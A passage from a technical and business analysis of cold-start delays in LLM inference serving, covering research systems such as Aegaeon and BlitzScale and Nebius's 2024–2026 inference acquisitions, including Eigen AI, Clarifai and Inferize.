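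A new GPU type, an engine update or a different way of splitting the model can also make saved state useless, so the operator has to recreate it. Public cloud customers bring containers with many different library versions, and Lou and colleagues consider it impractical to prepare the software for each one. A managed inference provider chooses the engine itself, so it has far fewer combinations to prepare.

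### Two methods applied to a five-minute start

Suppose a start takes 300 seconds, of which 140 go to loading 140 GB of weights at 1 GB per second. An operator first moves the weights to local SSDs and reads them at 10 GB per second. The operator then saves the compiled code and CUDA graphs, which take a tenth as long to restore as to create. The last row of the table shows the spare capacity for the same example service, calculated with the earlier formula, S = gT/μ.

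| Stage | Ordinary start | Faster loading | Faster loading and saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the container | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Start the engine and load libraries | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Load the weights | 140 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| Compile the model and record CUDA graphs | 100 s | 100 s | 10 s |
| Total | 300 s | 174 s | 84 s |
| Spare GPUs needed | 120 | 72 | 40 |

Each method makes one stage ten times faster, but together they make the whole start only 3.6 times faster. Neither method shortens the container and library stages, which now take 60 of the 84 seconds. Even infinitely fast SSDs would save only another 14 seconds. The operator could save the same 14 seconds without new hardware by loading the weights while the container and the engine start. To get below a minute, the operator has to shorten the container and library stages, perhaps by keeping the container on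 the server or restoring a snapshot of the whole engine.

The start-up stages also affect one another, which a test of one stage can miss. In *Fork in the Road*, Chai, Zhou and colleagues studied cold starts in large production systems, not only those for AI models. They criticise earlier research for speeding up isolated parts of the start and neglecting how they work together.

Engineers can remove some of the delay without new research. Runpod, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, cut a model's start-up time from 324 to 91 seconds by changing four vLLM settings. The model had 32 billion weights at 8 bits each and ran on two Nvidia H200s. Runpod says the changes needed no custom code and did not slow the answers. This was the company's own test on one model, but it suggests a provider should check its vLLM settings before crediting a new system with a large gain over ordinary vLLM.

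### Sharing GPUs among models

A provider can let many models share a pool of GPUs instead of starting each model faster on its own GPUs. This suits platforms with many models that each have few users. The best-known example is Alibaba's Aegaeon, which Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented at a leading conference on operating systems.

Sharing a GPU between models is difficult because answers vary in length. If the GPU is generating a long answer with model A when a request for model B arrives, B's user could wait a minute or more for A to finish. Aegaeon can switch models between tokens. The GPU pauses A partway through its answer, generates some tokens with B and later returns to A. This works only if switching takes little time compared with generating, so the engine can't do a full cold start at every switch.

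Aegaeon reduced the number of Nvidia H20 GPUs used from 1,192 to 213, or by 82%, in a test that ran for several months in Model Studio, Alibaba's online marketplace for models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has put Aegaeon's core technologies into regular use there.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because the pool served dozens of models with up to 72 billion weights and demand on the marketplace was very uneven. Particle.news' *Alibaba Cloud’s Aegaeon Cuts Nvidia GPU Needs by 82% in SOSP Paper* reports that 17.7% of the allocated GPUs handled only 1.35% of the requests. On average, each of the other GPUs handled about 16 times as many. If pooling removed 82% of the little-used GPUs and left the rest alone, the total number of GPUs would fall by 14.5%. That would still be a large saving,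 but a provider can't expect to cut its whole fleet by 82%.

Pooling rarely used models on shared GPUs, as Aegaeon does, leaves a provider with fewer cold starts to speed up, so sharing partly competes with fast loading. Griffin (2025), in *Alibaba slashes AI training GPUs by 82 percent in world first*, reports that Aegaeon achieved 1.5 to 9 times the goodput (work completed within the promised response times) of ServerlessLLM and MuxServe, another sharing system. But a busy model leaves no idle GPU time for others to use, and it still needs new replicas when demand rises.

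*Prism* (2025) describes memory ballooning, in which models on the same GPU give up or take over memory as their needs change. *LLM-Mesh* (2025) also uses the servers' CPUs to run small and medium-sized models. These CPUs are often idle, and recent Intel versions have built-in circuits for AI calculations.

*C2CServe* (2026) uses the fast link between CPU and GPU in some newer Nvidia hardware, and a feature that divides one GPU into several smaller ones. Fu and colleagues report that the link in Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip runs at 900 GB per second. At that rate, 70 GB of weights would move from the CPU's memory to the GPU in less than a tenth of a second. Hardware like this could make some of the older work on loading unnecessary, but only for models already in the CPU's memory.

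### Costs, limits and availability

Keeping models in main memory takes a lot of space. Yu and colleagues simulated servers that could hold three models in main memory and 12 on SSDs, with each model receiving one request a minute. More than 95% of the models stayed in memory for less than 15 seconds before another displaced them. Loading a 70-billion-weight model from SSD instead took over 30 seconds on the team's hardware, about ten times as long as loading it from memory.

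Copying weights between GPUs can slow down the requests those GPUs are serving. When Zhang and colleagues copied weights without regard to other traffic, the copy took 1.5 times as long and the longest delays between tokens grew by 50%. BlitzScale avoids most of this by choosing sources and destinations so that the weights travel in the opposite direction to live traffic, since network links can carry data both ways at once. That requires detailed control over the network, which a company that rents its servers may not have.

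HydraServe has a different drawback, since it occupies up to four GPUs for a model that needs one. It releases the extra GPUs after a short time, but they have to be available when the start begins. They may not be when demand surges and the shared pool is almost empty.

Most of the test models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The experiments on ServerlessLLM, BlitzScale, λScale and HydraServe used models with at most 72 billion weights. λScale requires a model to fit in a single server. Its example server has 640 GB of GPU memory, which is too little for one trillion weights at one byte each. Many large models now divide their layers into "experts" and use only a few experts for each token. Operators often spread the experts over many GPUs and may want to add GPUs to a running replica instead of starting another. BlitzScale leaves this for future work, and *FastEEP* (October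 2026) is about scaling within a single replica of such a model.

Comparisons between the systems are also weak. BlitzScale, λScale and HydraServe all compare their results with ServerlessLLM, but each ran it on its own hardware, and λScale used its own implementation of it. Readers therefore can't rank the three by their published gains, or multiply the gains to predict what a combination would achieve.

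A provider can still get much of this work for free. The ServerlessLLM and BlitzScale teams have released their code, and the λScale team promised to release theirs once a conference accepted the paper. Spheron, which sells GPU time, already recommends weight streaming, GPU snapshots and smaller containers to ordinary customers in its guide *GPU Cold Start on Serverless LLM Inference* (2026). Large cloud providers, including Alibaba and Huawei Cloud, also build their own systems. Huawei Cloud has described a serverless platform, *DEEPSERVE*, that addresses cold starts, scheduling and the inference engine.

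Turning research code into a dependable service takes work. HydraServe's first version alone added about 3,200 lines to vLLM. A provider that adopted such changes would have to adapt them whenever vLLM changed and test them with every model and GPU type it offers. Even customers of the largest clouds still face slow starts. Meir Lador's *A Guide to AI Cold Starts on Cloud Run* (2026) describes developers who faced delays of up to 20 seconds on Google's serverless platform. Some had moved back to Google's Kubernetes service to avoid them.

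## How Nebius built an inference business, 2024 to mid-2026

Nebius started out renting GPUs to customers who ran their own models, so dealing with slow model startup was mostly up to them. When Nebius moved into managed inference, it became responsible for startup times.

### From Yandex to GPU rental

Nebius used to be Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent company of the Russian internet group Yandex. In February 2024 it agreed to sell the group's Russian businesses to a consortium, and it announced the final closing that July in *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024). The deal valued the businesses at about $5.4 billion. Yandex N.V. received $2.8 billion in cash and the rest in its own shares. Shareholders approved the name Nebius Group in August, according to Cyprus Mail's *Yandex NV renamed Nebius Group after Russia split* (2024), and the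 founder, Arkady Volozh, said he wanted the company to build infrastructure for AI.

The company kept about 1,300 employees and a data centre in Finland. Oladimeji (2024), in *Yandex remained as Nebius Group*, quotes the company's plan to reach tens of thousands of GPUs by expanding that site, building new ones mainly in Europe and installing GPUs in other companies' data centres.

Nebius's largest contracts were for hardware. On 8 September 2025 it announced that it would supply Microsoft with dedicated capacity from a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement* puts the contract at $17.4 billion until 2031, or up to $19.4 billion if Microsoft buys more. On 11 November 2025 Nebius announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion. On 16 March 2026 it announced a second five-year contract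 with Meta, for $12 billion of dedicated capacity from early 2027.

These commitments total more than $32 billion. The announcements don't give the share of Nebius's GPUs that the contracts will occupy, but deals this large probably take up much of the capacity it is building. Microsoft and Meta bring their own software, so Nebius would earn nothing extra on that capacity from a faster way to start models.

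In an unusual clause of the second Meta contract, Meta agreed to buy up to $15 billion of additional capacity in certain future clusters. Nebius plans to offer that capacity to other cloud customers first and sell Meta whatever is left, which makes it less risky for Nebius to build ahead of demand.

Nebius holds back some of its computing power for Token Factory instead of selling it in multiyear bulk deals, as The Next Web reported, and charges premium prices for short-notice inference contracts. Some neoclouds leave inference to specialist companies, which resell the neoclouds' GPUs as a managed service. Chernin told the same outlet that Nebius didn't want to supply the infrastructure while another company dealt with the customers.

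### What Token Factory sells

Nebius launched Token Factory on 5 November 2025 as the successor to AI Studio, an earlier inference service, and moved AI Studio's users over automatically. The models available at launch included DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS. Nebius gave the total as more than 60 models in one part of the announcement and more than 40 in another.

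Customers who pay by the token can choose between two versions of a model, Fast and Base. Nebius recommends Fast for chats and other interactive uses, and Base for large jobs where cost matters more than speed. Providers can offer this choice by varying how many requests a replica handles at once. When it handles fewer, each user gets tokens sooner, but the GPU produces fewer tokens in total, so each token costs more.

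Nebius also sells tools for adapting models. Customers can train a model further on their own data (fine-tuning) or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). Nebius says this can cut the cost and delay of inference by up to 70%. Running the resulting weights on a dedicated endpoint was still a beta feature, available on request, according to Nebius's *FAQ & Troubleshooting*.

A customer setting up a dedicated endpoint first chooses the hardware for a single replica. Nebius' *Best Practices* advises starting small, then moving to a better GPU or adding GPUs to the replica if it responds too slowly. Additional replicas let the endpoint handle more requests at once, but they don't make a slow replica faster. The customer then sets the autoscaling limits.

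A new endpoint starts as "not ready", becomes "partially ready" once some replicas can answer requests, and is "ready" when it reaches full capacity. Nebius' *Lifecycle & Readiness Status* tells customers to contact support if an endpoint stays partially ready for more than three hours. This threshold is for reporting faults, so it gives little indication of how long a normal start takes.

Nebius doesn't charge for time spent provisioning capacity or restarting a replica, so it generally pays for the GPUs during a cold start, even on a dedicated endpoint. The policy is less clear about partially ready endpoints, since one passage makes any endpoint with a running replica billable and another exempts partially ready ones. The direct cost of a cold start is small. If a replica with two H100s takes five minutes to start, Nebius loses a sixth of a GPU-hour, or 50 cents at a rental price of $3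 per GPU-hour. The GPUs it keeps free so that customers can scale up are likely to cost far more.

Nebius advertises a time to first token of less than a second. This can only apply to replicas that are already running, because even small models take much longer than that to start in vLLM.

Nebius advertises 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Its product page presents this as a service-level agreement (SLA), a contractual promise. But elsewhere Nebius tells customers that dedicated endpoints they set up themselves have no formal SLA unless their contract includes one. For these endpoints, it cites past performance, with about 99.9% of requests succeeding in an average month. That success rate is a poor measure of delays, because a request that waits in a queue during a cold start may still succeed.

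Prosus, an e-commerce group, says autoscaling on its dedicated Nebius endpoints lets it process up to 200 billion tokens a day, or about 139 million a minute. Nebius's launch announcement mentions workloads of hundreds of millions of requests a minute, but the product page gives the same figure in tokens, which is much more plausible.

By March 2026, Token Factory already had several ways to get more tokens out of each GPU. Futurum Group's *From Proof of Concept to Inference ROI* (2026) lists quantization, speculative decoding and KV cache offloading. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which saves time when most of the guesses are right. KV cache offloading moves intermediate results out of GPU memory when the GPU doesn't need them immediately, which makes room for other requests. Futurum Group advises companies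 that appear in its paper, so its list of features is easier to trust than its praise for the service.

Nebius's own engineers had also worked on routing, the choice of which replica receives a request. In one test with vLLM, they sent requests to replicas that already had part of the text in their KV cache. Nebius reported that, with the same model, hardware and traffic, the average time per step fell by nearly half and the 95th-percentile delay fell from over a minute to under 20 seconds.

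### Tavily: web search for agents

On 10 February 2026 Nebius announced that it would buy Tavily, an Israeli startup that provides web search for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. The model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so an agent that needs current information sends a query to a service like Tavily and adds the results to the model's next prompt.

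Nebius didn't disclose the price. SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure giant Nebius buys agentic search startup Tavily* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that put Tavily's price at $275 million, rising to as much as $400 million if the startup met certain targets.

Tavily gave Nebius another service to sell to companies that build agents. It may also increase their use of Token Factory, because search results make prompts longer and customers pay for input tokens. But Tavily doesn't help a GPU produce tokens faster or a replica start sooner.

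### Eigen AI: more tokens from each GPU

Nebius's next purchase focused on the models themselves. On 1 May 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Eigen AI, a 20-person Californian startup, for about $643 million. The price consisted of about $98 million in cash and 3.8 million Nebius shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026), so shares made up roughly 85% of it.

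Two of Eigen's founders, Ryan Hanrui Wang and Wei-Chen Wang, came from an MIT laboratory that works on making AI models more efficient. The third, Di Jin, had worked on Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 after their initial training. Nebius planned to put Eigen's software into Token Factory and have the founders set up an engineering and research office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Wei-Chen Wang is known for work on activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ), a way of storing weights in four bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round every weight, and careless rounding makes the model's answers worse. AWQ limits the damage by protecting the weights that matter most. These are the weights that the model multiplies by large numbers, since rounding errors in them do more harm. To find them, AWQ runs the model on sample text and records which inputs to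 each layer tend to be large.

Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.14 is usually multiplied by an input of 10, so the correct product is 1.4. Ordinary rounding stores the weight as 0.1 and gives 1.0, an error of 0.4. AWQ can double the weight to 0.28 before rounding, which gives 0.3, and halve the input to 5. The product is then 1.5, an error of 0.1. This works as long as the doubled weight isn't so large that the values have to be spaced further apart, so AWQ has to choose its multipliers carefully.

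At four bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB, which fits on one H100. It can also generate text faster, because the GPU has to read the weights from memory for every new token. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 TB per second, so two H100s need at least 21 milliseconds to read 140 GB. That limits each user to about 48 tokens a second without speculative decoding. The same two GPUs can read 35 GB in about 5 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 190 tokens a second.

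Real gains are smaller because the GPU also has to read the KV cache and convert the weights back to 16 bits before it calculates with them. Smaller weights also help less when a replica serves many requests together, because the GPU reads the weights once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Quantization still helps a busy replica by leaving more room for the KV cache. In a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, each token takes about 0.33 MB of cache at 16 bits. With 16-bit weights, two H100s have about 20 GB left, enough for about 61,000 tokens, or 15 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. With four-bit weights, they have about 125 GB left, enough for 95 such conversations. Both numbers are upper limits because the engine needs some of this memory for other purposes.

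Engineers can also shrink the cache by storing its numbers with fewer bits or by leaving out tokens that hardly affect the answer. Ryan Hanrui Wang's best-known research, SpAtten, takes the second approach by estimating how much each token matters and dropping the least important ones, so later layers have less to read and calculate. SpAtten was a design for a specialised chip, so Eigen could not simply install it on Nvidia GPUs, but the same idea can guide software for them.

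Eigen also writes faster GPU code. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. An efficient kernel expands a few four-bit weights at a time to 16 bits inside the chip and multiplies them immediately. If it instead wrote the expanded weights back to memory for the next kernel to read, the GPU would move more data than if the weights had never been quantized. Engineers may have to rewrite these kernels for each type of GPU and each new model design.

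Competitors can also use AWQ, which is public and which Nebius itself calls the standard for running models at four bits. Token Factory already offered quantization before the deal. Nebius mainly gained a team that could apply such methods quickly to each new open model, along with Eigen's own software. Belkhit (2026), in *Nebius Strengthens Its Token Factory with Eigen AI and Clarifai*, similarly argues that cloud companies buy inference startups more for their people than for their technology.

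The public evidence of Eigen's speed is thin. Nebius said that open models the two companies had optimised together "ranked among the fastest on Artificial Analysis", a firm that tests AI models and the services that run them. Nebius didn't identify the models or give their exact ranks or the dates. Belkhit places this work earlier in 2026 but gives no figures either.

Nebius claims on its product page that it ranks second or better worldwide for DeepSeek R1 0528, at 248 output tokens per second, up to three times as fast as the largest cloud companies. The page doesn't date the test or mention Eigen. DeepSeek released that model in May 2025, and the other models on the page are of a similar age, so the result probably predates the collaboration. If so, it is evidence of what Nebius's own engineers could do. Output speed measures a replica that is already running.

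### Clarifai: deciding what runs where

On 12 May 2026, less than two weeks after the Eigen announcement, Nebius announced a deal with Clarifai, an AI company that had started in image recognition. Nebius hired the core engineering and research team, bought Clarifai's patents on inference and related technology, and took a permanent licence to its current inference software, but did not buy the company itself. Clarifai can still license the same software to others. The licence excludes the older image-recognition models and everything connected with Clarifai's work for the US government and military. Neither side disclosed the price.

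Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, became Nebius's senior vice president for research. His team's research areas include long-term memory for AI models and models that simulate the world, which have little to do with keeping GPUs busy. The engineers who joined Nebius's infrastructure teams and the licensed software for what Clarifai calls compute orchestration are more relevant to Token Factory.

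Of the two May deals, Nebius says Eigen improves the model and Clarifai improves the system around it. Compute orchestration generally means deciding which models run on which GPUs, how many replicas each model gets, and when to start, move or stop them. Orchestration software may also put several small models on one GPU. The aim is to serve the same requests with fewer GPUs, even if each model runs no faster.

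Suppose two servers have eight GPUs each, and each server runs a small model on two of them. Twelve GPUs are free, but a model that needs eight GPUs in one server can't start. If the orchestration software had put both small models on the same server, the large one could start at once. Good placement can therefore remove a long wait at the beginning of a cold start, but it doesn't speed up later stages such as loading the weights or recording CUDA graphs.

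Belkhit notes that better utilization would let Nebius serve more customers while GPUs are scarce. But neither Belkhit nor Nebius gives a figure for how much Clarifai's software improves utilization.

### What the deals did for start-up time

The three deals improved different parts of the service, and only two of them could have affected cold starts.

| Deal | Part of the service | Likely effect on a cold start |
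|---|---|---|
| Tavily | Web search for customers' agents | None |
| Eigen AI | Speed and memory use of a running model | Less time to load the weights |
| Clarifai | Placement and number of replicas | Less waiting for free GPUs; effect on later stages unknown |

Eigen could shorten start times substantially. In the earlier example of a 300-second start, loading 140 GB of weights took 140 seconds. At four bits per weight, loading would take 35 seconds, which would cut the whole start to 195 seconds if the other stages stayed the same.

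Faster replicas also reduce the number of spares needed. In the formula S = gT/μ, doubling the requests each replica can serve (μ) halves the spare capacity (S). The example service needed 15 spare replicas, or 120 GPUs. With replicas twice as fast, it would need eight, or 64 GPUs. Adding the 195-second start would reduce that to five, or 40 GPUs. Eigen's work may therefore have left fewer idle GPUs for later improvements in start-up time to eliminate. However, each GPU left idle would waste twice as many potential tokens.

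It isn't clear whether Clarifai's technology already shortened the later stages of start-up. Orchestration software can shorten them, as ServerlessLLM does by keeping weights on the servers, but Nebius's announcement doesn't mention start-up time.

Nebius's own software had not removed the delay in starting new model replicas. Before the Inferize deal, Nebius advised customers to keep more replicas running if "cold starts are unacceptable", and fewer if they could accept an occasional warm-up. Nebius's *Operating Dedicated Endpoint* likewise tells customers to plan for "a short warm-up period" when they add replicas, but doesn't say how long it lasts. When Nebius bought Inferize in October, it said the startup's technology "cuts time to launch and scale large AI models", so it evidently still saw room for improvement. Outsiders can't tell how much, because no start-up time for Token Factory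 is available from before the purchase.

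## From Granulate to the sale of Inferize, 2018 to October 2026

Both founders of Inferize, Guy Bortnikov and Lior Gorbonos, came from Granulate, an Israeli startup whose software helped companies run their applications on fewer servers. Intel bought Granulate in 2022 and closed it two and a half years later.

### Granulate and Intel

A server's operating system, usually Linux, divides processor time and memory among the running tasks, using general rules that seldom suit any one application perfectly. Granulate's software learned how a customer's application behaved and made adjustments while the application ran. According to Intel (2022), this reduced CPU load and the application's delays without customers having to change their code. An application that needs half as much CPU time can run on roughly half as many servers.

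Granulate's chief executive, Asaf Ezra, said that the startup and Intel could together help customers achieve five times the throughput. Intel's announcement included no test results to support that figure.

Granulate went through Ignite, Intel's programme for young companies, in 2019. The two companies had also worked together for about a year on software for Xeon, Intel's line of server CPUs, before Intel announced the purchase on 31 March 2022. Intel did not disclose the price. CTech's *Intel to acquire Granulate for $650 million* put it at $650 million, more than 14 times the $45 million that Granulate had raised. Granulate employed about 125 people, and Globes' *Intel buys Israeli cloud optimization co Granulate* reported that $100 million of the price would go to them.

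Intel had wanted to sell cloud software to businesses. By 2024 it was short of cash and had dropped that idea to concentrate on making chips, as Globes' *Intel weighs up future of $650m Israeli acquisition Granulate* (2024) reported. It tried to sell Granulate but found no buyer. In late October it discontinued the product and laid off all of Granulate's more than 100 employees, according to CTech's *Intel shuts down Granulate less than three years after $650M acquisition*. Globes' *Intel closes Granulate, lays off dozens* adds that some employees stayed for a few months to help close it.

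The closure is weak evidence about the software's quality, since Intel was cutting 15,000 jobs at the time. The lack of a buyer is a worse sign, although Intel had already merged Granulate into its own organisation, which may have made it hard to sell separately.

Orbach describes Bortnikov and Gorbonos as members of Granulate's founding team, a looser term than "co-founders" that can include a startup's first employees. A Chinese report, 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)收购以色列初创公司Inferize加码AI推理业务 交易金额最高或达1.5亿美元* (2026), calls Bortnikov a co-founder. This is probably wrong, because CTech in 2022 and Globes in 2024 both named only Ezra and Tal Saiag as founders.

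Granulate worked on CPUs and Inferize works on GPUs, but the problems overlap. During most of a cold start, the GPU waits while the CPU loads libraries, compiles code and prepares the model. Engineers who have spent years making Linux programs run faster would know a good deal about those stages. Like Bortnikov and Gorbonos, former Granulate executive Noam Salinger moved into inference. He leads Impala AI, which raised $11 million to help businesses run language models more cheaply, according to Ynetnews' *Impala AI emerges from stealth with $11 million seed round*.

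### Nine months in stealth

Bortnikov became Inferize's chief executive and Gorbonos its chief technology officer. Scott (2026), in *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Acquires Inferize To Eliminate Idle GPU Costs In AI Inference*, dates the founding to January 2026. That makes the company about nine months old when Nebius announced the purchase on 1 October, although Globes and Orbach say ten. They may have counted January and October as full months, or the founders may have started work in December, before they formally set up the company.

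The startup's seed money, its first outside funding, came from TLV Partners, an Israeli venture capital fund. Globes calls TLV the only investor, but Orbach says it led a round that also included "prominent angel investors", individuals who invest their own money. Orbach's account is more detailed, and both could be right if Globes counted only funds.

TLV had also given Granulate seed money, so it had grounds to back Inferize that didn't depend on a product. Its managing partner, Shahar Tzafrir, told Globes that the fund already knew the team and its abilities from that investment, and that the founders chose TLV for the same reason.

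Nebius says Inferize had a working prototype within three months, which would have been April at the latest. A prototype can show that an idea works with just one model and one type of GPU, and Nebius hasn't said how close Inferize's prototype was by October to being reliable enough for Token Factory. The startup had 17 employees, didn't publicise its work and had no product on sale.

### What Nebius announced

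*Nebius acquires Inferize to strengthen Nebius Token Factory's production inference stack* lists two benefits under its title: the technology, and "deeply experienced systems engineering talent" for Nebius's inference business.

Danila Shtan, Nebius's chief technology officer, explained the purchase by saying that efficient inference takes more than fast GPUs and optimised models, 金融界 reports. The whole system also has to respond to changes in demand, including by making extra computing power available quickly. Inferize brought technology that speeds this up and engineers who know GPU systems well. This explanation fits the order of Nebius's purchases in 2026. Eigen AI had worked on the models and Clarifai on where to run them, so the remaining problem was how long a new replica takes to start.

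Shtan expects Inferize's engineers to do much more than add their software to Token Factory. Bortnikov described the team's aim as "serving more customer demand from every GPU", which covers far more than cold starts. According to Scott, Nebius gave no date for finishing the integration.

Nebius says the technology can be used to change a model's weights, for instance during reinforcement learning, as well as to handle surges in demand (Scott, *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Acquires Inferize To Boost AI Inference Platform Capabilities*, 2026).

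Reinforcement learning is a form of training that depends heavily on inference. The model answers a large batch of questions, and software scores the answers. The training system then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The replicas need the new weights before they can produce the next batch, and a training run may repeat this cycle hundreds of times. If the replicas spend ten minutes generating answers and then two minutes waiting for new weights, their GPUs are idle 17% of the time. If the update takes 12 seconds instead, the idle share falls to 2%.

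This second use is a small clue to Inferize's method. A replica that only needs new weights is already running, so it can usually keep its container, libraries, compiled code and CUDA graphs. Software that only saved and restored these would hardly shorten the update. If Nebius's description is accurate, Inferize has probably found a way to deliver weights faster, perhaps in combination with other methods.

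Nebius has not explained how the technology works or published a benchmark, such as a named model's start time with and without it. Without even one figure, the claim that the software "cuts time to launch" could mean a cut from five minutes to four or from five minutes to ten seconds. Nebius said a little more about Eigen AI in May, when it mentioned rankings by an outside testing firm.

Investors barely reacted to the announcement. Nebius shares rose by up to 1.9% before the market opened that day, according to Scott. The shares had more than doubled in six months, so a move of that size could easily have had another cause.

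### What Nebius paid

Globes cited its own sources for an estimate of $100 million to $130 million, while Orbach didn't say who had estimated $100 million to $150 million. The first range falls within the second, but the estimates may not be independent, because Israel's technology industry is small and the same few people may have briefed both reporters. Founders and investors benefit from a reputation for lucrative sales, so anyone close to them has a reason to quote a high number.

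Other coverage adds no evidence. 金融界 repeats the estimate from the newspaper Calcalist, which publishes CTech, where Orbach's article appeared. NEWSru.co.il's *Nebius приобрела израильский ИИ-стартап Inferize через десять месяцев после его создания* (2026), which draws on the Israeli newspaper TheMarker, says only that the companies did not disclose the sum.

Nebius hasn't said how it divided the payment between cash and shares. Shares made up about 85% of the price of Eigen AI. If Nebius paid for Inferize similarly, it spent only $15 million to $23 million in cash, and most of the cost fell on its existing shareholders, who now own a slightly smaller part of the company. It also isn't public whether any of the payment depends on later results, as it reportedly did with Tavily, or on the engineers staying.

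The price looks different when set against the number of people who came with each company.

| Company and buyer | Price | Employees | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granulate, Intel (2022) | $650 million (press reports) | About 125 | $5.2 million |
| Eigen AI, Nebius (May 2026) | $643 million (disclosed) | 20 | $32 million |
| Inferize, Nebius (October 2026) | $100–150 million (press estimates) | 17 | $5.9–8.8 million |

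By this measure, Inferize was much cheaper than Eigen AI. Eigen's founders were well known for their research, and the company had already optimised models with Nebius, so Nebius could judge the results on its own service before agreeing to a price. Nebius (2026) called Eigen's software "battle-tested" when it announced that deal, a description that could not apply to Inferize's prototype, which had no customers.

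Nebius's deal looks worse next to Intel's purchase of Granulate, which was four years old and had a product and paying customers. Intel paid slightly less per employee than Nebius did for Inferize, which had neither. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, though, because Intel bought Granulate just before the value of technology startups fell sharply, and in 2026 AI companies were competing hard for engineers who understand inference.

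Price per employee is also a poor measure of what employees receive. At Granulate, the $100 million for the staff averaged $800,000 each, less than a sixth of the price per employee. The rest of the price went mainly to the founders and investors. The split at Inferize is unknown.

### A team or a technology?

Belkhit argued after the Eigen and Clarifai deals that cloud companies buy inference startups mainly for their people. One reason to read the Inferize deal the same way is that the startup was so young. If all 17 employees had worked there from the first day, they would have done less than 13 years of work in total. The true figure must be lower, because new companies hire gradually. Even at $1 million per engineer per year, including GPUs for testing, 13 years of work would cost $13 million. If the press estimates are right, Nebius paid at least seven times that.

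So the price can't reflect what the software cost to make. Nebius could have given its own engineers the same budget, and they could have started from published research, some of it with free code. The prototype took three months to build, so a strong competitor could hope to match it fairly soon, unless it rests on an idea others haven't had.

But the same figures make it less likely that Nebius only wanted more staff. Even in a tight market, $6 million to $9 million per person is a lot to pay to recruit engineers. Nebius could have offered them large salaries without paying the startup's investors. It also had a specific use for the software, since Token Factory's customers still had to plan around cold starts, and Bortnikov said the technology could go "straight into the platform". Nebius presumably tested the prototype before paying, although it hasn't said so.

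Buying the whole company doesn't show whether Nebius mainly wanted Inferize's engineers or its code. Unlike Clarifai, Inferize had no older products or government work to leave behind, so buying all of it was the simplest way to get both.

Nebius may have paid part of the price to avoid a delay. The day after it announced the Clarifai deal, it published an essay, *The AI cloud will be won at the software layer*, with a section headed "Execution speed is the moat". To build its own version, Nebius would have had to find engineers with the right background or take them off other projects, then wait for a prototype and the work that follows one. That could easily take a year, during which Nebius would keep paying for spare GPUs. Rivals were buying software companies too. Scott lists four that CoreWeave, another neocloud, had acquired, although none is known for faster model starts.

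The team probably accounts for more of the price than the code does. The prototype showed that these engineers could quickly solve a problem Nebius had, which is hard to learn from a job interview. Inference engines and GPUs also change so often that the software will need constant rewriting, and the people who wrote it are best placed to do that. This reading would be wrong if Inferize had found a much faster method that others couldn't easily copy, but only a published result or a patent could show that.

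Nebius's accounts may eventually help show whether it bought Inferize mainly for its technology or its team. If the deal closed on the day it was announced, it belongs to the fourth quarter of 2026, whose results are due in 2027. A buyer normally records a separate value for the technology it acquires, but not for the team, which is included in goodwill, the part of the price that exceeds the value of everything the buyer can identify. Payments that engineers lose if they leave generally count as wages, not part of the price. A low value for the technology and large payments of that kind would suggest that Nebius mainly wanted the team. However, companies often combine small acquisitions in their accounts, so the figures for Inferize may never appear separately.

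## What faster starts could be worth to Nebius

Nebius published its third-quarter results on 12 November 2026. The quarter ended on 30 September, the day before Nebius announced the purchase, so the results can't include any benefit from Inferize. They do show how short of capacity Nebius is and how much it pays to add more, and the value of a freed GPU depends largely on those two things.

### A company short of capacity

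Nebius's third-quarter revenue was $980.8 million, up 68% from the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). Analysts had expected about $907.5 million. Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million, but it also had $112.5 million in interest costs and a one-off charge of $49.5 million for converting bonds into shares. The net loss was $37.5 million, as 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026) reports.

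The shares fell almost 17% that day anyway, according to a German market report, *Nebius* (2026). They closed at $107.13 on 16 November, 30.7% below their level before the results, according to Phillips's *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (2026).

Nebius's forecasts explain much of the alarm. The company now expects capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, of about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). Its earlier forecast for 2026 was $20 billion to $25 billion. It expects 2026 revenue at the bottom of its earlier range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion, and 2027 revenue of only $12 billion to $13 billion.

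Some of the capacity that Nebius planned to use in other companies' data centres will also arrive late, in the first half of 2027. This includes later stages of its New Jersey project. *Bauverzug* (2026), another German report, attributes the delays to missing power connections. Nebius says the customers' contracts remain in force.

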